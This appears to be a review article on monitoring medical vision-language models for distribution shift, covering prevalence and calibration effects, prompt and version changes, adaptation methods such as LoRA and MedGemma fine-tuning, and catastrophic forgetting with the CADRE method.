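# Safety Monitoring of Medical Vision-Language Models When Clinical Data Change

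## Medical image-and-text models, changing clinical data and what monitoring tracks

A vision-language model (VLM) is a computer model that processes images and text together. Developers train medical VLMs on scans, microscope slides and photographs paired with written descriptions. Clinicians can use them to sort images by finding, answer questions about an image, or draft the usual report that accompanies it. Most medical VLMs began as general-purpose models that developers later adapted to medical data.

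Hospitals keep changing after they install a medical vision-language model. A radiology department replaces a scanner, a screening programme starts to invite younger patients, an outbreak raises the share of abnormal chest X-rays, or the supplier retires the model and offers a successor. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data on which its developers built or tested it. When the difference develops over time in a deployed system, it is usually called drift. Safety monitoring means noticing when such a change has made the model's outputs less trustworthy, often before anyone knows the right answers.

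The review *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) treats performance loss from drift as a risk, not a certainty. It cites Vela and colleagues, who found degradation over time in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs from several fields, but warns against reading that figure as the share of pathology tools that will get worse.

### Two kinds of model and one chest X-ray

The *MedGemma Technical Report* (Sellergren et al., 2025) introduced a family of open medical models from Google and includes a chest X-ray that can illustrate both main kinds of VLM. The radiologist's impression listed consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air) in the lower left lung, a small-to-medium left pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall), and similar but lesser findings on the right.

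A contrastive VLM scores how well an image and a text match. Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*, trained one called CheXzero on 377,110 pairs of chest X-rays and radiology reports. It learned to predict which report belonged to which X-ray, so nobody had to label findings by hand. To classify a new image, they compared how well the image matched a positive phrase such as "consolidation" with how well it matched "no consolidation". On a separate test set, CheXzero reached an average AUC of 0.889 over five conditions. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

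MedSigLIP, the contrastive model in Google's family, works the same way with more phrases. One part of the model turns the X-ray into a list of numbers, v, and another part turns each phrase into a list of the same length. Averaging the phrases that mean "present" gives t₁, and averaging those that mean "absent" gives t₀. The score for the finding, up to a scaling constant, is

exp(cos(v, t₁)) / [exp(cos(v, t₁)) + exp(cos(v, t₀))],

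where cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. For pleural effusion the "absent" phrases include "no evidence of pleural effusion" and "normal study". The "present" phrases are "left pleural effusion", "right pleural effusion" and "bilateral pleural effusions". MedSigLIP's AUC for effusion was 0.914, which is good. But the three "present" phrases collapse into one average, so a high score for this patient would mean fluid somewhere, with no indication of the side.

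A generative VLM writes free text. One example, MedGemma 4B, joins the same image component to a language model. Its developers asked it to briefly describe the X-ray and name the most likely condition. The answer described an opacity in the left lower lung that suggested a possible effusion or consolidation, and called the right lung "relatively clear". The radiologist had recorded lesser findings in the right lung, so the answer would pass only if the grader checked for the main finding alone.

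The same kind of model can draft a full report. In the Google evaluation, one chest radiologist compared drafts for 306 cases with the original reports and rated the draft equal or better in 68% of normal studies and 49% of abnormal ones. These percentages are rough because the only reviewer knew which report came from the model. If the gap is real, a clinic that starts to receive sicker patients will get worse drafts on average, even if the model stays the same.

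### Three kinds of shift

Let X be the input, here an image with any accompanying clinical details, and Y the correct answer, such as "effusion present". P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs, P(Y) is how common each answer is, and P(Y|X) is how likely each answer is for a given input. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) classifies data shifts by which of these changes and what stays fixed.

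- **Covariate shift:** P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Developers train a model on elderly patients and a hospital uses it on younger ones, with the same diagnostic logic.
- **Prevalence shift**, also called label shift: P(Y) changes while P(X|Y), the appearance of each class, stays the same. During an influenza season more of the X-rays show pneumonia, but pneumonia looks as it did before.
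- **Concept shift:** P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same. A new guideline redefines a condition, and an image that counted as negative last year now counts as positive.

These shifts are harder to separate in hospitals than their definitions suggest. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y)P(Y)/P(X), so a change in prevalence also alters P(Y|X) and usually P(X). The defining feature of a prevalence shift is that the appearance of each class, P(X|Y), stays fixed. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, add that covariate shift assumes a fixed P(Y|X), which hospitals typically cannot verify without explicit testing.

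Knowing the type of shift isn't enough to predict whether performance will improve or decline. *The impact of updated imaging software* (2025) tested several machine-learning models for breast cancer that use ultrasound measurements of tissue stiffness. It compared their performance on data from the original imaging software and from an updated version. Two of the models did better on the updated software's data and one did worse.

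### What a change in prevalence does to a positive result

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. Both depend only on how the model scores each class, so a pure prevalence shift does not change them or AUC. However, it greatly changes how likely a flagged patient is to have the condition. The table shows results for 1,000 patients, using a model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

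| Per 1,000 patients | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 18 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 2 |
| False flags | 45 | 49 |
| All flags | 135 | 67 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 27% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.5% | 94.9% |

At 10% disease prevalence, two in three of the model's flags are correct, but at 2% only about one in four are. Overall accuracy still rises slightly, because more of the patients are healthy and the model classifies most healthy patients correctly. A radiologist who learned to trust the tool in a high-risk clinic has good reason to trust its flags less in a screening programme.

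A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Among cases that score 0.8, for example, about 80% should have the condition. Prevalence shift breaks calibration too. In the example, a flag multiplies the odds of disease by 18 (0.90 divided by 0.05) at either prevalence, but the starting odds fall from 1 in 9 to 1 in 49. A model that still attaches 67% to its flags at the lower prevalence is badly overconfident. Guan and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which a sepsis model from a hospital with a 10% rate would understate risk at a hospital with 20%. They also cite a study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which, over nine years, calibration worsened while the ranking of patients by risk held steady, so monitoring AUC alone would have missed the decline.

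### New wording and new model versions

A VLM's output depends on the image, the accompanying text and the model itself. The three shifts above concern the images and their correct answers. Two further changes, to the text and to the model, affect neither, so a monitor that only compares incoming images with a reference set (data from a period of acceptable performance) cannot detect them.

One such change is new wording. *How Does Diverse Interpretability of Textual Prompts Impact Medical Vision-Language Zero-Shot Tasks?* (2024) tested phrases for 14 chest findings rewritten in several styles. In one set of results, the AUC for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) was 0.877 with the baseline phrases and 0.421 with plain-English ones, which is worse than guessing. The effect varied by finding. Plain English lowered the AUC for hernia only from 0.955 to 0.888 and raised it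 for fibrosis from 0.647 to 0.737. Some models are less sensitive to wording. *Making the Most of Text Semantics to Improve Biomedical Vision–Language Processing* (2022), which introduced the early chest X-ray model BioViL, reports that replacing "findings suggesting pneumonia" with "findings consistent with pneumonia" changed BioViL's scores by less than 0.01. It attributes the greater sensitivity of other models to text components that represent synonyms inconsistently.

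The worked examples that users sometimes put into a generative model's prompt also affect its output. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) varied the demographic mix of such examples in two tasks, detecting pneumothorax and judging whether skin lesions were malignant. The models picked up disease rates for each patient group from the examples, and performance differed between groups even after the researchers controlled for those rates. A department that replaces its example cases therefore changes its diagnostic system, though it may consider the replacement routine.

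The other change is an update by the supplier, which is sometimes announced in advance. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records that on November 18, 2025 the company told developers it would remove the model chatgpt-4o-latest from its programming interface on February 17, 2026, and named a replacement. This is a general chat model, not a medical product, but any hospital software built on it had three months to switch. OpenAI also warns that software relying on its models may need occasional updates to keep working. Other changes are unannounced, which *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* (2026) calls service drift. *Conversational AI for Automated Patient Questionnaire Completion* (2026), which describes a health-questionnaire chatbot, reports that prompts that worked with GPT-4o failed or needed further tuning with GPT-5. It recommends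 staying on a fixed, dated version of the model and re-testing whenever developers suspect a silent update.

An updated model can improve overall but get worse at a particular task. In the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the updated 4B model raised accuracy from 51.3% to 64.7% on MRI classification and from 64.9% to 76.8% on grading diabetic eye disease, but its score on SLAKE, a set of questions about radiology images, fell from 72.3 to 59.8. The developers call this a minor regression and note that SLAKE scoring counts word overlap with non-standardized reference answers. The objection is fair, since a correct answer in a different style loses points, but a 12.5-point drop would still warrant a check by anyone using the old model for that purpose. The developers also rewrote prompts between versions and acknowledge that prompt changes sometimes affected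 scores significantly, so the comparison reflects changes to both the model and the prompts.

An average score also doesn't show which cases changed. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define a negative flip as a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. They compared old and new versions of open language models on general, non-medical tasks. On one programming test, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 of the analysed problems, depending on the pair of versions, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those. No single warning signal predicted the flips across all tasks and updates. A clinician could similarly find that an updated tool gets a familiar type of case wrong that it used to handle, with nothing in the release notes to suggest it.

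Hospitals that run a frozen copy of a model avoid unexpected updates, which the first MedGemma report lists as a reason to choose an open model over a hosted one. But freezing the model does not protect against changes in the patients or the scanners.

### Errors that average accuracy hides

Safety-relevant performance concerns the errors most likely to harm someone. For medical VLMs, these include missed urgent findings, invented findings, findings reported on the wrong side of the body, errors concentrated in one patient group, and poor calibration. Any of these can get worse while average performance still looks acceptable.

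Urgent findings are rare, so they have little effect on an average score. At 2% prevalence, a program that never flags anyone is 98% accurate, which is higher than the accuracy of the model in the table. A score that only checks whether the true findings appear in a report does not detect invented findings, a form of hallucination. A wrong-side error changes only one word, so a drafted report that puts a left effusion on the right may match the radiologist's text almost perfectly by word overlap. The report also receives a perfect score if the classifier used for scoring labels an effusion on either side as "present".

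Overall sensitivity can hide large differences between patient groups. A sensitivity of 90% can mean 93% in nine-tenths of the patients who have the condition and 60% in the remaining tenth. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) compared a chest X-ray model with board-certified radiologists and found that the model's underdiagnosis, meaning failure to detect disease that was present, differed between demographic groups significantly more than the radiologists' did for all three conditions compared.

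Measuring any of this requires labels, the answers that reviewers treat as correct. Dolin and colleagues describe labels after deployment as "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". A biopsy result may take days and a follow-up scan months, and a patient whose scan looked clear may never have another test. Labels are therefore missing mostly for negative results, which include the missed findings, so sensitivity is harder to measure than the share of flags that are right. Reviewing a random sample gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity. At 2% prevalence, 500 reviewed cases contain about ten positive cases, so a single miss changes the estimate by ten percentage points.

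### Testing before use and monitoring during use

Testing before use happens once, on a fixed set of cases for which the hospital has collected labels. Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, recommend a local test set that represents the hospital's own patients, with results broken down by scanner, protocol and care setting. They compare the results to an antibiogram, a hospital's table of which antibiotics work against its local bacteria, and both go out of date.

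Monitoring during use follows a stream of new cases, most of them unlabeled. When labels are available, Guan and colleagues define degradation as a drop in a performance measure below its original value by more than a preset margin. When labels are missing, the monitor compares the current distribution of inputs or outputs with an earlier one and raises an alarm if the distance between them passes a threshold. The difference that triggers this alarm may or may not be harmful. Statistical tests can help separate real differences from chance variation.

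A hospital can watch five kinds of signal.

| Signal | What to record | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Scanner, protocol and software changes; patient age and sex; image features; prompt wording | A revised diagnostic definition; an update to the model |
| Outputs | Number of alerts; frequency of each finding; confidence scores | Errors that leave the totals unchanged, such as left for right |
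| User behaviour | Overrides; disagreements with the radiologist; edits to drafted reports | Errors that the clinician accepted |
| Labelled samples | Expert review of chosen cases, with results by patient group | Rare errors, if the sample is small |
| Outcomes | Treatment patterns; delays; later diagnoses; patient outcomes | The cause, since much besides the model affects them |

Awais and Rehman consider tracking alert volume, override rates, disagreements, equipment changes and unexpected failures a minimum that a department without data scientists can manage. Since expert review of every case is unrealistic, they suggest sampling disagreements, overrides and known safety events. This finds errors efficiently, but the sample seldom includes cases in which the radiologist and the model made the same mistake, so reviewers also need some random cases to estimate how common errors are.

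Dolin and colleagues wrote their framework for models that predict a label or a risk. They note that generative models add difficulties, including changing prompts, output that varies from run to run, and hallucination. Monitoring should therefore also record the model version and the exact prompt. The review *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (2026) recommends separating supplier updates from local changes, since each may need its own monitoring and re-testing.

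The earlier example shows why one signal is seldom enough. When prevalence fell from 10% to 2%, flags dropped from 135 to 67 per 1,000 patients. The same drop would occur if prevalence stayed at 10% but sensitivity fell from 90% to 22%, leaving 22 correct flags and 45 false ones. In the first case the model misses 2 patients per 1,000, and in the second it misses 78. A version log or a record of new referral patterns may suggest which has happened, but someone has to check a sample of the unflagged cases to confirm it.

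## How general models are adapted to medicine

Developers usually make a medical VLM by fitting a general model to medical data, a step called domain adaptation. The parts of the model they change and the data they use affect what the model can do at first and what a later update can damage.

A generative VLM has three parts. The image encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, the connector converts those lists into a form the language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) describes these parts in MedGemma 4B. Its encoder has 400 million weights and reduces an image of 896 by 896 pixels to 256 image tokens, which the language model processes much like pieces of words. The language model, Gemma 3, has 34 layers and holds most of the system's roughly four billion weights. A contrastive VLM has a text encoder in place of the language model.

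| Method | Data it needs | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Continued contrastive training | Images with their reports or captions | Image encoder, often the text encoder too |
| Tuning the image encoder | Images with labels or reports | Image encoder |
| Training the connector | Images with reports or captions | Connector |
| Instruction tuning | Images with questions and model answers | Usually the language model, sometimes the other parts |
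| Reinforcement learning | Images, prompts and a rule for scoring answers | Usually the language model |
| Prompting and retrieval | Instructions, worked examples, or a store of cases and documents | None |

### What each method trains

Continued contrastive training repeats the matching task that produced the general model, now with medical pairs. Take a batch of N images and their N reports, and let s(i, j) be the similarity between image i and report j. The usual loss for image i is

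−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ],

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates close scores. Training lowers the loss by raising each image's similarity to its own report and reducing its similarity to the others. Medical data fit this scheme badly in one respect. Two patients with clear lungs have nearly identical reports, yet the loss penalises the model for matching one patient's image with the other's report. Alzubaidi, Nezami and Behzad (2025), in *Scaling Down to Scale Up*, describe an earlier model, MedCLIP, whose loss compares meanings instead. It outperformed competitors with about 20,000 training pairs where they had used 200,000.

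Google used a similar method to adapt the encoder for MedGemma. It started with SigLIP, a general contrastive model, and trained it on over 33 million medical image-text pairs, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report*. About 32.6 million of those pairs, or 98%, contained small patches of microscope slides. The remaining 635,000 contained X-ray, CT, MRI, skin or eye images. Google also kept SigLIP's original data in the training set and gave the medical data a weight of only 2%, so that the encoder would retain its general abilities.

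A developer with labelled images can also train the encoder directly as a classifier. *Lost in the Hype* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared this with the more common approach of fine-tuning a whole generative model to write the class name. On chest X-rays of young children, fine-tuning MedGemma 1.5 to write the answer gave 70.0% accuracy, while training its encoder as a classifier gave 85.2%. On breast ultrasound, the figures were 89.3% and 93.3%. The researchers conclude that training a model to produce text makes its image features less useful for distinguishing classes. However, a classifier can only choose from a fixed list of classes, and it needs a label for every training image.

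Training the connector alone takes much less computation. Alzubaidi and colleagues cite R2GenGPT, a report generator that trains about 5 million weights, 0.07% of its total, and leaves the language model frozen. But a connector cannot restore detail that the encoder failed to extract. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues attached small classifiers to every layer of 14 medical models to test how well each layer's outputs separated the classes. The connector made little difference to that separation, while encoders and language models varied widely.

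Instruction tuning teaches the model to answer requests. Each training example has an image, an instruction such as a question, and the desired output. LLaVA-Med, an early medical VLM, used roughly 600,000 biomedical examples of this kind, according to *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026). Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Instruction-Free Tuning of Large Vision Language Models for Medical Instruction Following* that a text-only version of GPT-4, rather than clinicians, wrote the questions and answers from image captions, without processing the images. Expert-written examples are better but expensive, so those datasets stay small.

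Kang and colleagues tried to do without such examples. They updated the encoder and connector using image-report pairs, froze the language model, and put a learned string of numbers where the question would normally go. After training, they removed the string so that users could ask ordinary questions in its place. They also shuffled the sentences of each report during training. Reports tend to list findings before the diagnosis, which lets a model guess the diagnosis from the preceding text with little use of the image.

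In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a rule scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Google used it for all of MedGemma's image training after pretraining because it generalised better there than imitating fixed answers. For whole microscope slides, the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* used ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the pathologist's diagnosis. This score barely drops if the model omits a "no", even though the omission can reverse the meaning. Google also used distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce a larger "teacher" model's probabilities for each next word. For version 1.5, it trained additional teacher models on CT, MRI and microscope slides.

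Prompting and retrieval do not change the model's weights. A prompt can assign a role, break a task into steps or include worked examples. Retrieval looks up relevant material for each case. Tip-Adapter, another method that Alzubaidi and colleagues describe, stores the encoder's output for a few labelled images and classifies a new image by its similarity to them. These stored examples affect the diagnoses, as the worked examples in a prompt do, so both belong in the version log. On its *MedGemma* page for developers, Google asks for the same level of validation after a prompt change as after any other adaptation.

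### LoRA

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. Full fine-tuning can change every entry. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes W and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has m rows and n columns, B is m by r and A is r by n, where the rank r is a small number that the developer picks. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A and B have 65,536 weights each, so the adapter adds 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of the original number, but BA can alter the layer's output along at most 16 of 4,096 directions. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (Nejati Manzari, Asgariandehkordi et al., 2026) writes the update as W + sBA, where s scales the correction. Developers commonly set B to zero at the start, so the adapted model is identical to the original until training begins.

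LoRA works with any of the training methods above. Alzubaidi and colleagues applied it to CT-CLIP, a contrastive model for chest CT, and trained 1.67 million of its 440 million parameters (0.38%). Using a sample of 1,000 scans, they raised the mean AUC over 18 findings from 0.613 to 0.689 and accuracy from 67.2% to 73.6%. The improvement is useful, but an AUC of 0.689 is closer to chance than to a perfect score. The scans also came from CT-RATE, the dataset used to train the original model, so the result is weak evidence of how the adapted model would perform on another hospital's scanners. Higher accuracy after LoRA also does not establish that the model relies more on the image.

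The saved adapter was 74 times smaller than a full copy of the model. A hospital could therefore keep one base model and load a different adapter for each task. The version log would then need to include the adapter as well as the base model.

### MedGemma and MedGemma 1.5

After changing the encoder, Google had to retrain the language model to work with it. It continued Gemma 3's original training with medical images and text mixed in at 10% weight, for about five passes through the medical data. It then used distillation and reinforcement learning. The chest X-ray training data came from one public collection, MIMIC-CXR, which contains images from a single Boston hospital.

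For version 1.5, the developers froze the encoder and continued training only the language model. They added 605,732 chest X-rays from an Indian hospital system, more than twice as many as in the first version's training set, along with CT and MRI studies and 335,825 whole microscope slides. The encoder accepts only flat images, so the software feeds it a CT or MRI study as up to 85 slices and a microscope slide as up to 126 patches.

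The table combines results from the two technical reports. The F1 score balances sensitivity against the share of flags that are correct. Gemini 3 Pro is a much larger general model from Google.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Source also used in training* | | | | |
| MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays (F1) | 81.2 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
| Diabetic eye disease (accuracy) | 14.4 | 64.9 | 76.8 | 63.4 |
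| Microscope patches (accuracy) | 37.1 | 69.8 | 70.0 | 59.1 |
| Skin conditions (accuracy) | 52.5 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 84.0 |
| *Source new to the model* | | | | |
| CheXpert chest X-rays (F1) | 32.6 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 51.2 |
| ChestX-ray14 chest X-rays (F1) | 32.0 | 50.1 | 48.4 | 46.9 |

The first round of adaptation clearly improved performance, including on the two chest X-ray collections that Google had not used during development. The largest gain, in eye disease, partly reflects Gemma 3's very low starting score, which was below the 20% expected from random guessing among the five grades. Performance barely improved on the hard questions in MedXpertQA, another unseen set, where accuracy on questions with images rose from 22.3% to 24.4%.

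The second round did not raise scores on unfamiliar chest X-rays, despite the added images from India. The score stayed flat on one collection and fell by 1.7 points on the other. The gains came in new kinds of task, such as drawing a box around an anatomical structure on a chest X-ray, where the average overlap with the correct box rose from 3% to 38%. CT classification improved from 58.2% to 61.1%, on a test where guessing would score 50%.

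The choice of cases and labels can move a score by tens of points. MedGemma scored 88.9 on one MIMIC-CXR test set and 40.5 on another from the same hospital. The first set used labels that radiologists had reviewed and excluded findings that a report didn't mention or described as uncertain. The second used the original labels and counted those cases as negative. MedGemma's lower score of 48.1 on CheXpert therefore may not be due to the change of hospital, and scores in the same column can't safely be compared.

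Google's fine-tuning experiments are better evidence of how an unfamiliar dataset can affect performance. On CRC100k, a collection of bowel-tissue patches new to the model, MedGemma scored an F1 of 32.8 as released and 94.5 after the developers fine-tuned it on the collection's training images. The first score was low even though nearly all of the encoder's medical training images were tissue patches. A hospital that had seen only the 69.8% on Google's own patches would have expected the released model to do much better on CRC100k.

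Adaptation also slightly lowered performance outside medicine. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, MedGemma 4B scored 39.1%, compared with 43.6% for Gemma 3.

### Adapted models against general ones

A medical model's advantage over its general base model shrinks, and can vanish, once both are trained on the target task. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned five medical models and the general models they came from on the same three datasets. On average, MedGemma 4B ended 1.66 points below Gemma 3, and MedGemma 1.5 ended 1.17 points above it. Three medical models built on Qwen2.5-VL, a general model from Alibaba, ended between 0.59 and 1.37 points above it. The datasets were small (the ultrasound set has 780 images), so a gap of about a point may reflect only a few test images. The evidence that medical models have no large advantage is stronger, since all five comparisons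 support it. The same study found that medical VLMs struggled to match even the average of older, much smaller image classifiers.

This is consistent with Google's results. Google mostly tested models without further training on the task, and the medical version performed far better in those tests. A clinic that plans to use a model without further training has more reason to prefer a medically adapted one than a clinic with several thousand labelled images of its own to train on.

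Medical models have mixed results against large general models. In the table, MedGemma 1.5 beats Gemini 3 Pro on eye disease and microscope patches, both from sources in its training data, but loses on skin conditions and CheXpert. It also scored 26.4% on MedXpertQA, compared with Gemini's 74.4%. *MEDLAYXPLAIN* (2026), a benchmark of explanations of medical images, gave MedGemma 27B a score of 67.2, between Gemini 2.5 Flash at 70.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.1. The 4B version scored 47.8, so size mattered at least as much as medical training. *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did better than two products sold to clinicians on text-only questions. Neither product is an imaging model, so this finding applies only loosely to vision-language models.

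Newer general models have narrowed some gaps. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) tested six and found that they understood medical images well. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, could accurately locate the pancreas in an abdominal CT scan, for example. On microscopy and pathology, however, the six scored between 14.1 and 23.8, far below both specialist models and people. They could often find the relevant structure but had trouble identifying its exact type. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) asked models to judge how well medical images line up, and only the most recent general models did well in most scenarios. Models fine-tuned locally for one task matched or beat them on that task but did worse on others.

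*A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) presents the strongest recent case for specialisation. Neuro-VL, trained on nearly one million brain-imaging studies from routine care, outperformed frontier, open-weight and specialised models at locating findings, diagnosis and report writing, on both its developers' own data and international data. Few medical fields have collected training data on that scale. *Med-RADIO* (2026) attributes the weakness of encoders that cover many kinds of medical image to this shortage. These encoders typically learn from millions of images, compared with billions for general encoders, and consistently perform worse than single-specialty models.

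On this evidence, medical training helps most when a developer has a large amount of data from one specialty and the hospital's images resemble that data. Any ranking of medical models against general ones should include its date, because suppliers release new general models every few months.

### Forgetting

A model that learns a new task can get worse at an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In a clinic, the danger is that nobody notices. For example, a department might update its model to read ultrasound and check the ultrasound results, but see no reason to retest it on tissue slides, which it read well last month.

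How much a model forgets depends heavily on which weights the update changes. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, taught general VLMs five skills in sequence, one of them answering medical questions, and tracked their scores on eight unrelated tests. Tuning the whole language model raised scores on the new skills by 31.8 points and lowered scores on the other tests by 23.3. Tuning only the attention layers, which control how the model combines information from different parts of the input, gained 24.9 points and lost 0.6. Tuning the image encoder gained 9.6 and lost 10.8.

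One possible explanation for the performance a model loses after training on a narrow task is that the training biases its choice of words. After training on counting, the model became more likely to produce numbers when asked to describe a picture. Some of the lost performance returned when the model later learned a different skill, which suggests that the knowledge was still there. Until performance recovers, however, the model may misread patients' scans.

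LoRA alone does not prevent a model from forgetting earlier tasks. W stays frozen, but the model computes with W + BA, and a second round of training overwrites the A and B that encoded the first task. Nejati Manzari and colleagues trained a model on an eye-disease dataset and then on pathology questions. With standard LoRA, it lost over 50% of its original accuracy on the first dataset. With their own method, MedQwen, which splits the adapter into several small ones and selects among them for each input, the loss was about 5%. Keeping a separate adapter for every task would also prevent overwriting, but the system would need a reliable way to select the right adapter for each image.

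Freezing the encoder doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its existing abilities either. MedGemma 1.5 had a frozen encoder, but in addition to the fall on radiology questions described earlier, its accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, dropped from 73.4% to 67.6%. *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as particularly effective at teaching complex tasks "without compromising existing model abilities". The losses don't refute this claim, because the model also underwent much other training and a change of prompts, but they do show that an update that includes reinforcement learning can still weaken some abilities.

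### CADRE: an attempt to limit forgetting

In *CADRE*, Jha, Singh and Chudal (2026) designed an update method to preserve a model's earlier skills. They froze BiomedCLIP, a contrastive model trained on biomedical images and text, then added rank-8 LoRA adapters to its image encoder and a small classifier on top. Training changed about 0.23% of the parameters, and two extra terms in the loss limit how much the model changes.

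The first is a penalty on moving important weights, known as elastic weight consolidation:

penalty = Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ is the current value of a trainable weight, θᵢ* is its value after the previous task, and Fᵢ is an estimate of how much the earlier tasks depend on it. In the ordinary version, F grows with every task and with the size of each task's loss, so a penalty strength that suits one order of tasks can be too weak or too strong for another. CADRE rescales each task's F to sum to 1 and multiplies the total from earlier tasks by at most 0.9 at each step, so the total never exceeds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, however many tasks there are. It also resets the penalty's strength at every step, normally so that the penalty equals 30% of the current task's loss.

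The second term discourages the adapted encoder from drifting away from the frozen original by penalising the average squared distance between their outputs on 64 fixed training images. CADRE also evaluates the model with a running average of its recent weights, which smooths out late changes.

Jha and colleagues trained each method on breast tissue slides, breast ultrasound and chest X-rays, one after another, with 600 images of each kind, half of them positive. They used two of the six possible orders and three random seeds, which gives six runs per method. Forgetting is the average drop from a task's best accuracy to its final accuracy.

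| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.746 | 0.084 |
| LoRA + weight penalty | 0.756 | 0.081 |
| LoRA + anchor | 0.754 | 0.075 |
| CADRE | 0.775 | 0.011 |

CADRE showed about a seventh as much forgetting as LoRA with the anchor (p = 0.023). Its average advantage over LoRA with the ordinary weight penalty was just as large, but that method's results varied so much that six runs were too few to settle the comparison (p = 0.072). This uncertainty matters because CADRE's main idea is a repair of that penalty. A second experiment gives the repair some support. When the researchers put the ordinary penalty back into CADRE and kept everything else the same, forgetting rose from 0.009 to 0.038 (p = 0.035). They made many such comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, so the p-values are only a rough guide.

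The experiment was also small. With 15% of the images held out, each task had about 90 test images, so forgetting of 0.075 amounts to roughly seven images and 0.011 to one. Even the best method found only 61% of abnormal chest X-rays. All test images came from the same sources as the training images, so the experiment did not test new scanners or changing disease rates. CADRE looks promising for reducing the forgetting that updates cause, but a hospital would still have to check each update.

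### Retraining as a response to drift

When a monitor detects drift, retraining the model on recent cases isn't always the right remedy. If only prevalence has changed, the model's probabilities can be corrected without changing its weights. In the earlier example, multiplying the odds attached to a flag by 9/49, the ratio of the new starting odds to the old, turns the outdated 67% into the correct 27%. This requires a good estimate of the new prevalence. A model retrained on the many abnormal X-rays from an outbreak would be wrong again when the outbreak ends.

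A new scanner that alters the images is a better reason to retrain. Fine-tuning on the right images can recover a lot of performance, as it did on bowel tissue, where the score rose from 32.8 to 94.5. But that gain depended on labels, which may arrive months later in a hospital. When a diagnostic definition is revised, the old test cases need new labels too, because some of their answers are no longer correct.

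Because of forgetting, every re-adaptation requires tests on all earlier tasks, including those the update was not meant to affect. If a department adds one task at a time and tests everything after each update, three tasks require 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 evaluations and ten require 55. The department cannot safely skip tests that the model passed last time, because in experiments by Zhu, Gong and colleagues, abilities dropped after one update and partly returned after another.

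The tests need enough cases. With 90 images and 85% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so a real loss of five points could easily be missed. The tests also need old cases to show what the model has forgotten. Jha and colleagues note that privacy rules often prevent hospitals from keeping past data to mix into later training. Rules that strict would also prevent hospitals from keeping old test images, so a department should settle early which test cases it may keep.

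Retraining also invalidates the monitor's baseline. The new model will produce different scores and wording for the same images, so the department has to collect a new reference set of outputs before it can interpret alarms again.

### What developers' reports can establish

A developer's technical report can show that adaptation improved results on the chosen benchmarks. The evidence for MedGemma is solid because its gains over Gemma 3 are large and extend to some datasets not used in development, and because Google also published several results in which MedGemma did worse.

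Such reports are limited even as measures of past performance. Google acknowledges that answers to older public benchmarks may have leaked into training data, which would inflate scores. Google also tuned the prompts for MedGemma 1.5 by hand. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 model card* states that nobody has evaluated the model for multi-turn conversations, and that it may be more sensitive to the exact prompt than Gemma 3. A hospital that writes its own prompts shouldn't expect to match the published scores.

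A benchmark of stored images cannot establish how a model will perform at a given hospital next year, with that hospital's scanners, patients and referral habits. Google states on its developer page that MedGemma "isn't yet clinical-grade" and needs validation for each intended use, and Golden and Mahvar write that the benchmark results do not imply safety in any particular medical application.

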